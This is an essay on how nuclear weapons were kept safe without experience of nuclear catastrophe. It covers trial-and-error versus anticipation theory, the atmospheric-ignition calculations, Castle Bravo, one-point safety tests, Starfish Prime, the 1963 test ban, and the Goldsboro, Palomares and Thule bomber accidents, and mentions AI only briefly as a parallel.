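# Governing nuclear weapons without experience of nuclear catastrophe, and what the record shows for AI

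## Why nuclear weapons could not be governed by trial and error

A nuclear weapon gets its explosive energy from splitting atomic nuclei, fusing them, or both. The United States used two against Japan in August 1945, and no state has used one in war since. Governments have since built tens of thousands more, many far more powerful than the bombs of 1945. They have had to keep these weapons from exploding in a fire or plane crash, prevent anyone from firing them without permission, and keep a computer fault from starting a war, all without having experienced most of the disasters they were trying to prevent. Artificial intelligence may pose a similar difficulty if its worst failures would leave nobody able to study them, so the nuclear record is worth examining in detail.

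### How failure makes a technology safer

Trial-and-error learning means making a technology safer by letting it fail, studying the failure and changing the design or the rules. Boilers, bridges, ships and aircraft all became safer largely in this way. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), a study of how the United States regulates hazardous civilian technologies, describes the steps as adopting a policy, watching its effects, correcting for the unwanted ones, and repeating the last two steps. One of its examples is Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania power station where a reactor core partly melted in March 1979. American regulators afterwards changed the rules on operator training, control panels, maintenance and emergency procedures. The accident did little harm to health, exposing people living within fifty miles to, on average, less than 1 percent of a year's background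 radiation, but it was a financial disaster for the company that owned the plant.

According to Morone and Woodhouse, trial and error works well only when the effects of an error are mild enough to bear and intelligible feedback arrives fairly soon. With pesticides, the feedback came too slowly. Persuasive evidence that DDT did harm took about twenty-five years to build up, and farmers kept spraying in the meantime.

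Failures also have to be frequent enough to compare. Morone and Woodhouse ask whether engineers should melt down a reactor on purpose to see what happens. Their main objection is that the engineers would learn too little. A meltdown can take many courses and one test would follow only a few of them, so even several tests would probably be inconclusive. Trial and error also requires that some people survive a failure to learn from it, which can be taken for granted with boilers.

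### Bostrom against waiting, Wildavsky against prevention

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that trial and error cannot work for existential risks. He classifies risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover, and defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He argues that human institutions and instincts developed in response to disasters that some people survived, such as epidemics, earthquakes, Chernobyl and two world wars. After an existential disaster, there would be no chance to apply the lesson, so people cannot rely on seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it. They need foresight and a willingness to make sacrifices for prevention before anyone has seen the harm. Bostrom adds that people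 may find it hard to take such risks seriously enough because they have never seen one come true.

The case against governing nuclear weapons by trial and error does not depend on nuclear war causing human extinction. Bostrom says only that the consequences of an all-out war between the United States and the Soviet Union "might have been persistent enough" to count as terminal for humanity, and that an exchange between India and Pakistan would not be an existential risk. Steve Fuller, replying to Bostrom for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, objects that a catastrophe that kills a large part of humanity is much more likely than one that kills everybody. If he is right, a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and some of them might learn from it. But a government that has lost its main cities has already suffered more harm than it can bear, and the people and institutions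 that would have investigated what went wrong may well be among the losses.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had the opposite worry, and argued for more than a decade that societies turn to prevention too readily. His *Anticipation versus Resilience* (1988) defines anticipation as control by a central mind that tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage, for example by banning a drug. It defines resilience as the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they have appeared and to bounce back, as a biomedical industry does when it can invent new drugs for new diseases.

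He had put the case for resilience most bluntly in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to the editor of *American Scientist* dated four days after the Three Mile Island accident began. "Without error there is no learning," he wrote, and a society that allows fewer trials leaves more of its errors uncorrected. A rule that forbade trials without a guarantee against error would have blocked the steam engine. He also thought prevention could make things worse. Far more harms are possible than have ever occurred, so guarding against all of them uses up resources and concentrates what is left in large organisations. Society then has fewer resources to respond when something unexpected happens.

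Aaron and Adam Wildavsky explain in an article for Econlib that anticipation works only if people know what harm to expect, how probable it is and which remedies will stop it without causing new trouble. They think people often cannot know all this. They favour learning by experience, and cite the American death rate from accidents of all kinds, which has fallen by half since 1900. Better medicine and greater wealth must account for some of that fall. The fall is evidence about accidents that kill a few people at a time, but it has little bearing on a single event that kills millions.

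Wildavsky considered the choice between resilience and anticipation a matter of balance. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner 1978) accepted that where the slightest error might spread through a whole system and cause catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. He and Bostrom therefore disagree less about general nuclear war than their reputations suggest. The part of Wildavsky's argument that still applies concerns knowledge. In his 1988 review of Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety*, Martin Katzman wrote that anticipation is worthwhile with familiar technologies whose consequences are not catastrophic, but difficult if not impossible with unfamiliar ones. Nuclear weapons in 1945 were both unfamiliar and catastrophic, so waiting for errors was intolerable, but the knowledge needed for prevention did not yet exist. Wildavsky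 had written in his letter, "If experience is unsafe, only theory is left," and much of the nuclear record consists of attempts to find something better than theory alone.

### The weapons and who holds them

A fission weapon works by a chain reaction. A neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split more nuclei. For a large explosion, the designer has to bring enough material together quickly enough for the reaction to multiply before the heat blows everything apart. The Hiroshima bomb fired one piece of uranium into another down a gun barrel. The Nagasaki bomb, like most later designs, used implosion, in which chemical explosive detonates all around a ball of plutonium and squeezes it. The accident problem comes from this chemical explosive, which can burn or detonate in a crash even if no one has given an order.

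A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, uses a fission explosion to compress and heat a second stage in which forms of hydrogen fuse. Engineers measure the yield of either type by the weight of TNT that would release the same energy. The bombs of 1945 yielded 15 to 21 kilotons (thousands of tons). Thermonuclear designs can reach megatons (millions of tons).

The warhead is the explosive device, and the delivery system is the aircraft or missile that carries it. A sound warhead can be in danger if the bomber carrying it is on fire.

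Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that these states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 were on missiles or at bases with aircraft. Of these, between 2,100 and 2,200 were on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. Russia and the United States own almost 86 percent of the total. China has the third most, with about 620.

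These are estimates, and Kristensen and Korda note that the nuclear-armed states are generally becoming less open. New START, the last treaty under which Russia and the United States declared their deployed strategic forces to each other, expired in February 2026. The public evidence on accidents, safety studies and false alarms is even more lopsided, because most of it is American. If the Soviet or Chinese record looks clean, that may be because nobody has released the files.

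### Four different failures

The phrase "nuclear catastrophe" covers at least four kinds of failure, and trial and error breaks down at a different point in each.

An accidental detonation is a nuclear explosion that nobody ordered, caused by fire, impact, faulty wiring or human error. It might kill a great many people, but the country would most likely survive and could hold an inquiry, so in principle states could have learned from such accidents, as they did with boilers. But no government was willing to wait for the first one, and at a tense moment the explosion might have looked like the start of an attack.

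In unauthorised use, the weapon works as designed, but someone without authority sets it off, such as a bomber crew, a rogue officer or a thief. Locks, codes and rules that require two people to act together help prevent this, but making warheads resistant to fire does not. A state could survive one unauthorised explosion on its own soil, but an explosion on another nuclear power's territory might bring retaliation before anybody had established who gave the order.

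A launch on a false warning can happen even if every weapon works properly and every officer follows orders. Sensors or computers indicate an attack that is not under way, and leaders order a launch because they believe the warning. A ballistic missile travels between Russia and the United States in about half an hour, so leaders would have little time to check. False warnings do little harm in themselves, and crews and engineers have been able to study a number of them. But nobody has experienced the last step, in which leaders who believe a false warning launch missiles.

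General nuclear war is a large nuclear exchange between states. It could begin by choice, by escalation from a conventional war, or through one of the other three failures. It meets none of the conditions for learning by trial and error, because the harm is unbearable, there is no series of cases to compare, and there may be no functioning state left to change its rules. Even its physical effects are partly conjecture. Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that the climatic effects of a large nuclear war were not well known.

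### What Hiroshima and Nagasaki taught

The world has some experience of nuclear catastrophe, although people often say it has none. By the usual estimates, the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of 1945, and scientists have studied few disasters so closely.

American and Japanese teams surveyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki within months of the bombings. They mapped which buildings had fallen at what distance from the blast, and found that some reinforced-concrete frames still stood close to the centre, while wooden houses had collapsed and burned far beyond it. The flash had burned exposed skin more than three kilometres away. In Hiroshima separate fires had merged into a firestorm, whereas hills had sheltered part of Nagasaki. Doctors saw acute radiation sickness on a scale nobody had seen before, in people who had seemed unhurt and who then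 lost their hair, bled and died weeks later.

The slower effects took decades to emerge. A joint body of Japanese and American scientists, today the Radiation Effects Research Foundation, has followed about 120,000 people since 1950, including a comparison group who were away from the cities when the bombs fell. The researchers estimated each survivor's dose from where the person had been and what had shielded them. Leukaemia rates rose within a few years. Rates of other cancers rose later, roughly in proportion to dose, and the added risk lasted for life. The researchers have not found a clear increase in inherited disease among the survivors' children. The study leaves out those who died before 1950, but it remains a main basis for radiation limits around the world. Researchers could learn this much from two explosions because the bombs exposed many people to a wide range of doses, and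 because an intact country and outside help supported the work afterwards.

The same evidence leaves large gaps, including the effects of larger explosions. The radius of a given level of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of yield, so a one-megaton weapon, with about 67 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, should cause the same damage about four times as far away and over about sixteen times the area. This estimate extrapolates from the 1945 bombings and needed to be checked. Both bombs also exploded hundreds of metres up, too high to draw in much soil, so they provided little evidence about the heavy local fallout that a ground-level explosion produces.

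The bombings of 1945 also left gaps in the evidence about how people and organisations handle nuclear weapons. Japan had no nuclear weapons, so the bombings do not show how two nuclear-armed governments would behave once one had fired. There is little evidence even from conventional fighting between such states. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes the few days of combat between India and Pakistan in May 2025, which included Indian air strikes deep inside Pakistan, as a rare case of conventional conflict among nuclear powers. The 1945 missions did not test what happens when ordinary crews look after thousands of weapons on aircraft and missiles for decades. A naval officer loaded the Hiroshima bomb's propellant charge in flight, for fear that a crash on take-off would set the bomb off. That precaution suited a single bomb with a specialist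 on board. There were also no missile-warning networks in 1945, so the bombings gave no experience of false alarms from them.

States' only experience of nuclear attack is of two fission weapons used on the cities of a country that could not retaliate. The open record shows no accidental nuclear explosion, unauthorised launch, launch on a false warning or exchange between nuclear powers.

### What stood in for experience

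For those four failures, governments relied on substitutes for experience, meaning ways to learn about a catastrophe without living through one. Morone and Woodhouse recommend something similar for hazardous technologies in general, which is to let people make smaller or artificial errors where real ones would do too much harm. The closest substitute was the test explosion, a real detonation without a war. The nuclear powers stopped testing one after another, but the United States and Russia threatened late in 2025 to resume, as Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. Lesser accidents were another substitute. In bomber crashes and a missile explosion, warheads burned or broke open without a nuclear yield, and official inquiries examined some of these accidents. Scott Sagan argues in *Limits of safety* that the parochial interests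 of the organisations involved limited how much they learned. Safety engineers set a numerical target for the risk of an accidental detonation and designed warheads to meet it. False alarms tested the warning systems and launch controls. War games let officers and officials rehearse decisions they could not practise for real, and governments relied on calculation, and later also on computer simulation, for the rest.

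## Nuclear test explosions, 1945 to 1992

The United States conducted its first nuclear test, Trinity, in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945 and its last, Divider, under the Nevada desert on 23 September 1992. By the official count it carried out 1,054 tests, 24 of them jointly with Britain. Testing let failures happen on a small scale, at a place and time the experimenters had chosen and with instruments running. If a device did something its designers had not predicted, they could usually find out why and try again. This worked only for errors that a test site could contain, and three years before Trinity physicists had thought of one that would spread beyond it.

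### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a fission bomb would heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread through the atmosphere. A test explosion could not safely settle the question, because the test itself could start the reaction.

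Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took a train to Michigan to discuss the problem with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) report in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that both men thought more experiments were needed. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, estimated that the bomb would not produce the required temperature or pressure. The Trinity test went ahead on the basis of such calculations, although nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

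Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report, LA-602, in August 1946, a year after Trinity. They compared the energy that burning air would gain with the energy it would lose. When two nitrogen-14 nuclei fuse, the most energetic likely outcome is a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus, with a release of 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). The helium nucleus collides with its neighbours and keeps the air hot. But the nuclei also pass energy to electrons, and fast electrons emit X-rays when nuclei deflect them. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry the energy away. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller expressed the balance as a safety factor:

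safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain

If the safety factor is above 1, the reaction dies out. Because the true fusion rate was unknown, the physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that nitrogen nuclei reacted whenever they touched and that every reaction released the full 17.7 MeV. Even so, the safety factor stayed above 1 at every temperature. It fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at just above 10 MeV (more than 100 billion degrees).

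The safety margin was as thin as a factor of 1.6 only under pessimistic assumptions and at a temperature no bomb could produce in enough air. They estimated that heating a large enough sphere of air to that temperature would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of material, whereas the Nagasaki bomb had fissioned about one kilogram. In a sphere that large, the X-rays would also collide with hot electrons on their way out and carry off still more energy.

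Konopinski, Marvin and Teller nevertheless conceded that "some other less simple mode of burning" might sustain itself in the atmosphere. They wanted further work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". The historian Alex Wellerstein, who quotes their closing paragraphs on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, suspects that few people who know the story have read them.

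Popular accounts often put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, traces the figure to a 1959 magazine interview with Compton and points out that LA-602 contains no probability of catastrophe and no results from which to derive one. Bethe rejected the idea of a probability, writing in a reply quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* that ignition "is simply impossible".

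Bethe was right about the physics, but a calculation cannot by itself justify that much confidence. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this chance is one in a billion, but the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is flawed. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. A second, independent argument reduces this part of the risk.

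Physicists eventually had several such arguments about ignition, but only after the United States had taken the risk at Trinity. Bethe (2020), in an article first published in March 1946, compared the air around a bomb with the centres of ordinary stars, which are much hotter yet burn slowly. In the early 1950s, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used a purpose-built accelerator to measure nitrogen fusion and found it less likely than LA-602 had assumed. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain a spreading nuclear detonation under any circumstances.

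### Castle Bravo

Eight years after LA-602, American physicists made a serious mistake in another calculation about light nuclei. On 1 March 1954 they detonated a hydrogen device called Bravo, the first shot of the Castle series, on a reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. They expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it was 15, and Bravo remains the largest explosion the United States has set off.

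The fuel contained two forms of lithium. About 40 percent was lithium-6, which produces tritium when a neutron strikes it, and tritium fuses very readily. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers had assumed would be practically inert. But the energetic neutrons inside the explosion also split lithium-7, producing more tritium, so most of the supposedly inactive material was fuel. Ord and colleagues treat Bravo as a modelling failure because the nuclear theory was adequate but the modellers had neglected an important reaction. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), exactly how the scientists miscalculated remains classified.

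LA-602 had an omission too. Wiescher and Langanke note that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did not consider the reaction in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. By the 1960s, testing had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. The omission did not affect the answer on ignition, but the three physicists had not known that in advance.

Yields remained hard to predict in the rest of the Castle series. The next device, Romeo, yielded 11 megatons when about 4 were expected. Koon was expected to yield about 1 megaton but produced little more than a tenth of that.

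The larger yield only partly explains why Bravo harmed so many people. *Castle Bravo*, an official history (Kunkle and Ristvet 2013), argues that fallout would have reached inhabited islands even if the yield had been close to the design figure. The later 7-megaton Union shot produced a cloud of similar height and breadth, but Bravo stood on a reef, and its fireball drew up large particles of pulverised coral that fell back quickly. One fallout forecast had scaled up measurements by a factor of several thousand from Jangle, a 1951 series in Nevada whose surface shot yielded about 1.2 kilotons. *The Bravo Accident*, a chapter on the test, records that the task force downgraded the weather outlook to "unfavorable" the night before and moved its ships fifty miles further out, but did not postpone the shot.

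About five hours after the explosion, white powder began to fall on Rongelap Atoll, more than 100 miles from Bikini. Many islanders took it for snow, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* reports that they played in it and ate it. American forces evacuated them two days later, although Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, described the evacuation as immediate. The fallout significantly exposed 239 Marshall Islanders and 28 American servicemen at the time. Kunkle and Ristvet put the number of overexposed islanders at about 665. According to the National Security Archive, the US National Cancer Institute later estimated that fallout might account for as much as 55 percent of the cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and neighbouring Ailinginae.

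The ash also fell on the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, a Japanese fishing boat with 23 men aboard, fourteen miles outside the official danger area. The crew had received no warning. The National Security Archive cites later research that put their dose at 290 roentgens, compared with the 3.9 the Commission allowed its own staff. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September of a liver illness that radiation may have aggravated. The United States paid Japan $2 million in compensation. Most of the exposed Marshall Islanders received no compensation until the mid-1960s.

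After Bravo, the Navy enlarged the danger area tenfold, to 570,000 square miles. The original zone had been meant to stop other countries from measuring the explosions. Designers had learned how lithium-7 behaved and used that knowledge in later weapons. Bravo succeeded as trial and error because it exposed a mistake that further calculation might never have revealed. But the people who suffered most from the mistake had no part in the experiment and had not agreed to it.

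### Warheads less safe than believed

From 1955, American designers also used tests to find out what a warhead would do in an accident. If a bullet, fire or crash sets off the chemical explosive at one point, the explosive should squeeze the nuclear material too unevenly to start a large chain reaction. A warhead that gives no significant nuclear yield in these conditions is called one-point safe. Designers' calculations of whether a warhead was one-point safe were uncertain, so they set off the explosive at a single point and measured the nuclear yield.

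Several designs were less safe than their designers had believed. The best-known case is Coulomb-C, a safety experiment in Nevada in December 1957. The designers expected little or no nuclear yield, but the device released the equivalent of about 500 tons of TNT, roughly a thirtieth of the Hiroshima explosion. The same result in an accident at an air base would have been an unintended nuclear explosion.

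The laboratories changed the designs and tested again, until the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended testing in late 1958. Some doubts about warheads remained, and Los Alamos investigated them during the pause with experiments that released only trivial amounts of nuclear energy. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), a history of weapon safety work, lists one-point safety among the subjects engineers were still working on in 1967 and 1968, when officials were also setting a numerical standard for it.

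These safety experiments are the strongest evidence that testing can substitute for experience. Designers could reproduce the start of a possible accident without waiting for a bomber to crash, and the results came early enough to change weapons. But designers had to choose in advance where and how the explosive would go off, and a real crash could damage a warhead in ways nobody had thought to try.

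### Starfish Prime

The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed. On 9 July 1962, in a test called Starfish Prime, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead 400 kilometres above the Pacific, partly to learn how a nuclear explosion in space would affect radio, radar and missiles.

Physicists had predicted an electromagnetic pulse, a brief and very strong burst of radio energy. The actual pulse was far larger than they expected, according to Discover's *The 50th anniversary of Starfish Prime*. In Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, it put out hundreds of streetlights and disrupted telephone service. According to the American Physical Society, long conductors such as power lines pick up the pulse, which makes electrical networks vulnerable at such distances. The American physicist Conrad Longmire worked out the main mechanism only afterwards. Gamma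 rays from the explosion knock electrons out of air molecules, and the Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths so that together they radiate a pulse.

The damage to satellites took longer to appear. Electrons from the explosion's radioactive debris became trapped in the Earth's magnetic field and formed an artificial radiation belt that satellites repeatedly passed through. According to the APS account, the explosion damaged at least a third of the 24 satellites then in orbit. Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center names six damaged satellites, including Britain's first (Ariel 1), a Soviet satellite, and Telstar, an American communications satellite launched the day after the test.

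The United States cancelled a planned test at a higher altitude and began to shield military electronics against the pulse. It never had a chance to repeat the experiment on the electrical networks and satellites of later decades. About half a century later, the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency was still using the tests of the late 1950s and early 1960s to estimate how a high-altitude explosion would affect satellites.

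### Fallout and the 1963 treaty

The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963, bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Fallout had made testing a public issue. After Bravo, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on tests, and representatives of the Marshall Islands petitioned the United Nations to halt them. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a moratorium, arguing that the Soviet Union might break it after using the pause to catch up. Pressure to stop testing grew later in the 1950s, when scientists found strontium-90, a radioactive product of fission, in milk and children's teeth.

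Fallout explains the treaty's scope better than its timing. Governments had already known about the contamination for nine years, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave Washington and Moscow a new reason to agree. The parties could not agree on inspections to detect secret underground explosions, so they banned tests in the places from which fallout spread most widely and let underground testing continue. About four in five American tests took place underground. A year after the signing, the Federation of American Scientists judged that the treaty by itself did no more than "moderate the continuing arms race".

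The ban also stopped the three governments from setting off large surface explosions to study fallout, or explosions in space to study their effects. Designers could still measure yields and check one-point safety underground.

### What testing could not show

By 1992, decades of testing had made designers good at predicting yields. Marsh (1993), in *Nuclear Testing and the 1992 Moratorium*, a report for the US Navy, calls their record "remarkably good" and notes that new designs of the fission stage had performed excellently in their first tests. When Congress suspended testing in 1992, it allowed at most fifteen further tests before October 1996, mainly to add safety features to warheads. The government conducted none of them and has since assessed the condition of its warheads without nuclear test explosions.

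Tests provided much less evidence about the crews who handled weapons in service. Specialists spent months preparing most of the devices, and many were not usable weapons. The Castle devices lacked the features that protected production bombs against accidental detonation, and the director of Los Alamos thought it "very dubious" to fly one out of Honolulu. In 1956, the aircraft crew making the first American test drop of a megaton-range bomb missed the intended point by about four miles, and the scientists lost nearly all their measurements of how the device had worked. In May 1962, a submarine fired a missile with a live warhead, which exploded over the Pacific. That was the only time the United States tested a nuclear ballistic missile from launch to explosion, and the crew knew it was a test.

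A test explosion also involved no enemy. It could not show whether a computer would falsely report an attack, whether officers would believe the report, or what a president would do with a few minutes to decide.

Tests also could not show what thousands of explosions would do together. As early as March 1947, *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* (Reines, 1947), a Los Alamos report, estimated on paper how many atomic bombs it would take to contaminate the air. Atmospheric tests by all countries released a total of about 440 megatons between 1945 and 1980, mostly over deserts, oceans and remote islands. A general nuclear war in the early 1960s could have released several thousand megatons within days, much of it over cities. No test burned a city, so researchers could only calculate how much smoke hundreds of burning cities would produce and how it would affect the climate.

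## The bomber accidents at Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule

Several American B-52 bombers crashed in the 1960s with hydrogen bombs aboard. The crashes subjected weapons in service, rather than devices specialists had prepared for tests, to break-ups, falls and fires. The best-documented crashes happened at Goldsboro in North Carolina (1961), Palomares in Spain (1966) and Thule in Greenland (1968). None of these caused a nuclear explosion, but engineers could examine the wreckage to learn about accidental detonation.

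### Armed bombers in the air

All three aircraft were on airborne alert, the practice of keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bomber force, feared that Soviet missiles would destroy its aircraft on the ground. Arms Control Wonk (2013), a nuclear policy blog, describes the flights as a way to deter or survive a surprise attack. According to the National Security Archive, the warning radars of the early 1960s could give about 15 minutes' notice, which left little time for bombers to take off. SAC tested airborne alert from a base in Maine in late 1958 and soon ran it continuously, with bombers refuelling in mid-air on routes over the Arctic and the Mediterranean.

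Warhead designs were changing at the same time. In many early bombs, the nuclear core travelled in a separate capsule, which the crew inserted shortly before use. A crash could set off the chemical explosive, but the bomb could not produce a nuclear explosion without the core inside. The Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980* describe a typical case from August 1950, when a bomber carrying a bomb but no capsule crashed and burned at an air base in California. The bomb's explosive went off after 12 to 15 minutes, and the crash and the blast killed nineteen people.

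In the late 1950s, designers began sealing the core inside the weapon at the factory. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, explains that sealing protected the nuclear material, reduced maintenance and made weapons quicker to use. It also removed the simplest protection against an accidental detonation, so designers had to rely on switches to keep electrical energy away from the detonators. If the chemical explosive went off in a crash, it could now scatter plutonium.

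Before these accidents, Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission warned that a crash might scatter plutonium widely enough to require evacuation and a clean-up (National Security Archive, *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident*, 2014). The Joint Chiefs of Staff nevertheless called the risk of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor" in 1958, and an officer told President Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero". Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for most of a weapon's non-nuclear parts, were less confident. Their 1959 study described safety as "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages" and warned that an accidental explosion might look like the start of a war.

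### Goldsboro, January 1961

On 24 January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 failed as it was returning to its base near Goldsboro. National Geographic's *Remembering the night two atomic bombs fell—on North Carolina* reports that the Air Force and Boeing had realised a few weeks earlier that a recent modification could make the wings tear off. This aircraft was still due for its refit. It broke up between 10,000 and 2,000 feet, and five of the eight men aboard survived. Two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs fell out, each with a yield of about 4 megatons, more than 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

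In an attack, the crew would have pulled a safety pin from the bomb by a cord running to the cockpit and turned a switch from "safe" to "arm". The fall itself would have triggered most of the remaining steps. Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, quotes a Sandia review that sets out what happened to one of the two bombs:

1. As the aircraft twisted apart, it pulled out the safety pin and so armed a small generator.
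2. The bomb dropped from the bay and tugged a cable loose, and the generator began to supply power.
3. Pressure switches responded to the altitude, the parachute opened, a timer ran, and the bomb's batteries came on.
4. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire.

The bomb did not explode because the switch that the crew controlled was still at "safe".

In October 1969, Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia, assessed the Goldsboro accident in a memo subtitled "How I Learned to Mistrust the H-Bomb". He was correcting a popular account that had exaggerated the bomb's yield, so he was not trying to make the accident sound worse. According to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013), he counted four safety mechanisms. One had no effect in the air, and the break-up of the aircraft defeated two others. That left "one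 simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch". Jones concluded that the bomb was not safe enough for airborne alert.

A 28-volt signal from the aircraft operated the switch. Weaver notes in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that loose or shorted wires could accidentally supply the same voltage. Wellerstein describes an internal Sandia film in which engineers mention about thirty incidents where such a switch moved unintentionally. That is a poor record for the last barrier to a 4-megaton explosion, although calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many flights the switches made.

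People still dispute how close the bomb came to detonating. One engineer in the Sandia film says some would argue that it "worked exactly like designed", because the switch was there to prevent an unwanted detonation and did so. A Physics Forums thread, *Atom bomb nearly exploded over North Carolina in 1961*, quotes a blogger who dismisses the alarm as "unfounded hysteria", since two crew members had to apply aircraft power before the switch would turn. That describes normal use, whereas Jones was worried about a short circuit as the aircraft broke up. *Information Supplied by Nuclear Weapons Historian Chuck Hansen* adds that the unit that fires the detonators had not charged. This is consistent with the switch having held, but does not show that there was a further barrier behind it.

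The second bomb is evidence against the reassuring view. Its parachute did not open and its high-voltage battery never came on, so it was not close to a nuclear detonation. But Sandia's investigators found that the impact had turned the indicator on its switch to "armed", while also damaging the electrical contacts. A crash could therefore move the part that had kept the first bomb from detonating. The records conflict on whether the second bomb's chemical explosive went off. Sandia concluded in a 1987 review that it did, whereas the Department of Defense reported no explosion. Part of the bomb, containing uranium, is still under the farmland.

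### Palomares, January 1966

On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker above the coast of southern Spain, and seven of the eleven men on the two aircraft died. In October 1959 a B-52 carrying two nuclear weapons had hit its tanker over Kentucky, killing eight. SAC continued mid-air refuelling after that accident because airborne alert depended on it.

Four hydrogen bombs fell on or near the village of Palomares. One landed largely intact. The chemical explosive in two others went off on impact and scattered plutonium over fields and houses. Neither produced a nuclear yield, which is some evidence of one-point safety in a real crash, although two bombs are a small sample. American crews shipped about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation to the United States.

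The fourth bomb had fallen into the Mediterranean. A local fisherman had seen it come down, and Stevens records that a Sandia team calculated its likely path and predicted a position close to where searchers found it. The Navy nevertheless continued its own systematic search. It raised the bomb from about 2,850 feet of water on 7 April.

### Thule, January 1968

Two years later, on 21 January 1968, a B-52 was circling near Thule Air Base in north-west Greenland. The cabin was cold, so the crew turned up the heating. Hot air from the engines set fire to foam cushions stowed against a heating vent. The crew could not put out the fire, and when smoke filled the cabin they ejected near the base. One of the seven men died. The empty bomber flew on, turned and crashed on the sea ice about seven miles from the runway.

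The chemical explosive in all four bombs went off, again without a nuclear yield. Burning fuel spread plutonium across the ice. American and Danish crews worked through the polar winter to remove the contamination before the ice melted, and over four months collected about 237,000 cubic feet of ice, snow, water and debris. A uranium component from the fusion stage of one bomb was never found. A later BBC report suggested that a whole bomb was missing, but the National Security Archive finds the Danish researcher Svend Aage Christensen's argument against this convincing.

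Besides waiting for orders to attack, the bomber's crew watched the radar station at Thule. The station had one of the large radars that would detect Soviet missiles on their way to North America, and an attacker might have destroyed it first. If SAC lost contact with the station, it would need to know whether the cause was an attack or a broken cable, so it kept a B-52 flying within sight of the station around the clock to report what had happened.

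This arrangement had already proved useful on 24 November 1961, when SAC headquarters lost contact with its warning network on every line at once. Bomber crews across the United States started their engines. According to Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 mishaps that might have started a nuclear war*, SAC then reached a B-52 near Thule by radio, and its crew confirmed that there had been no attack. The supposedly separate lines all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

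### The backup as a source of danger

In *Limits of safety*, Scott Sagan argues that the Thule bomber endangered the warning system it was there to support. If one of its bombs had detonated near the base, headquarters would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same time, and SAC's sensors would have detected a nuclear explosion. A Soviet first strike on Thule would have looked almost the same. Even without a nuclear explosion, a crash into the radar would have cut off both sources at once and might have looked like a conventional attack.

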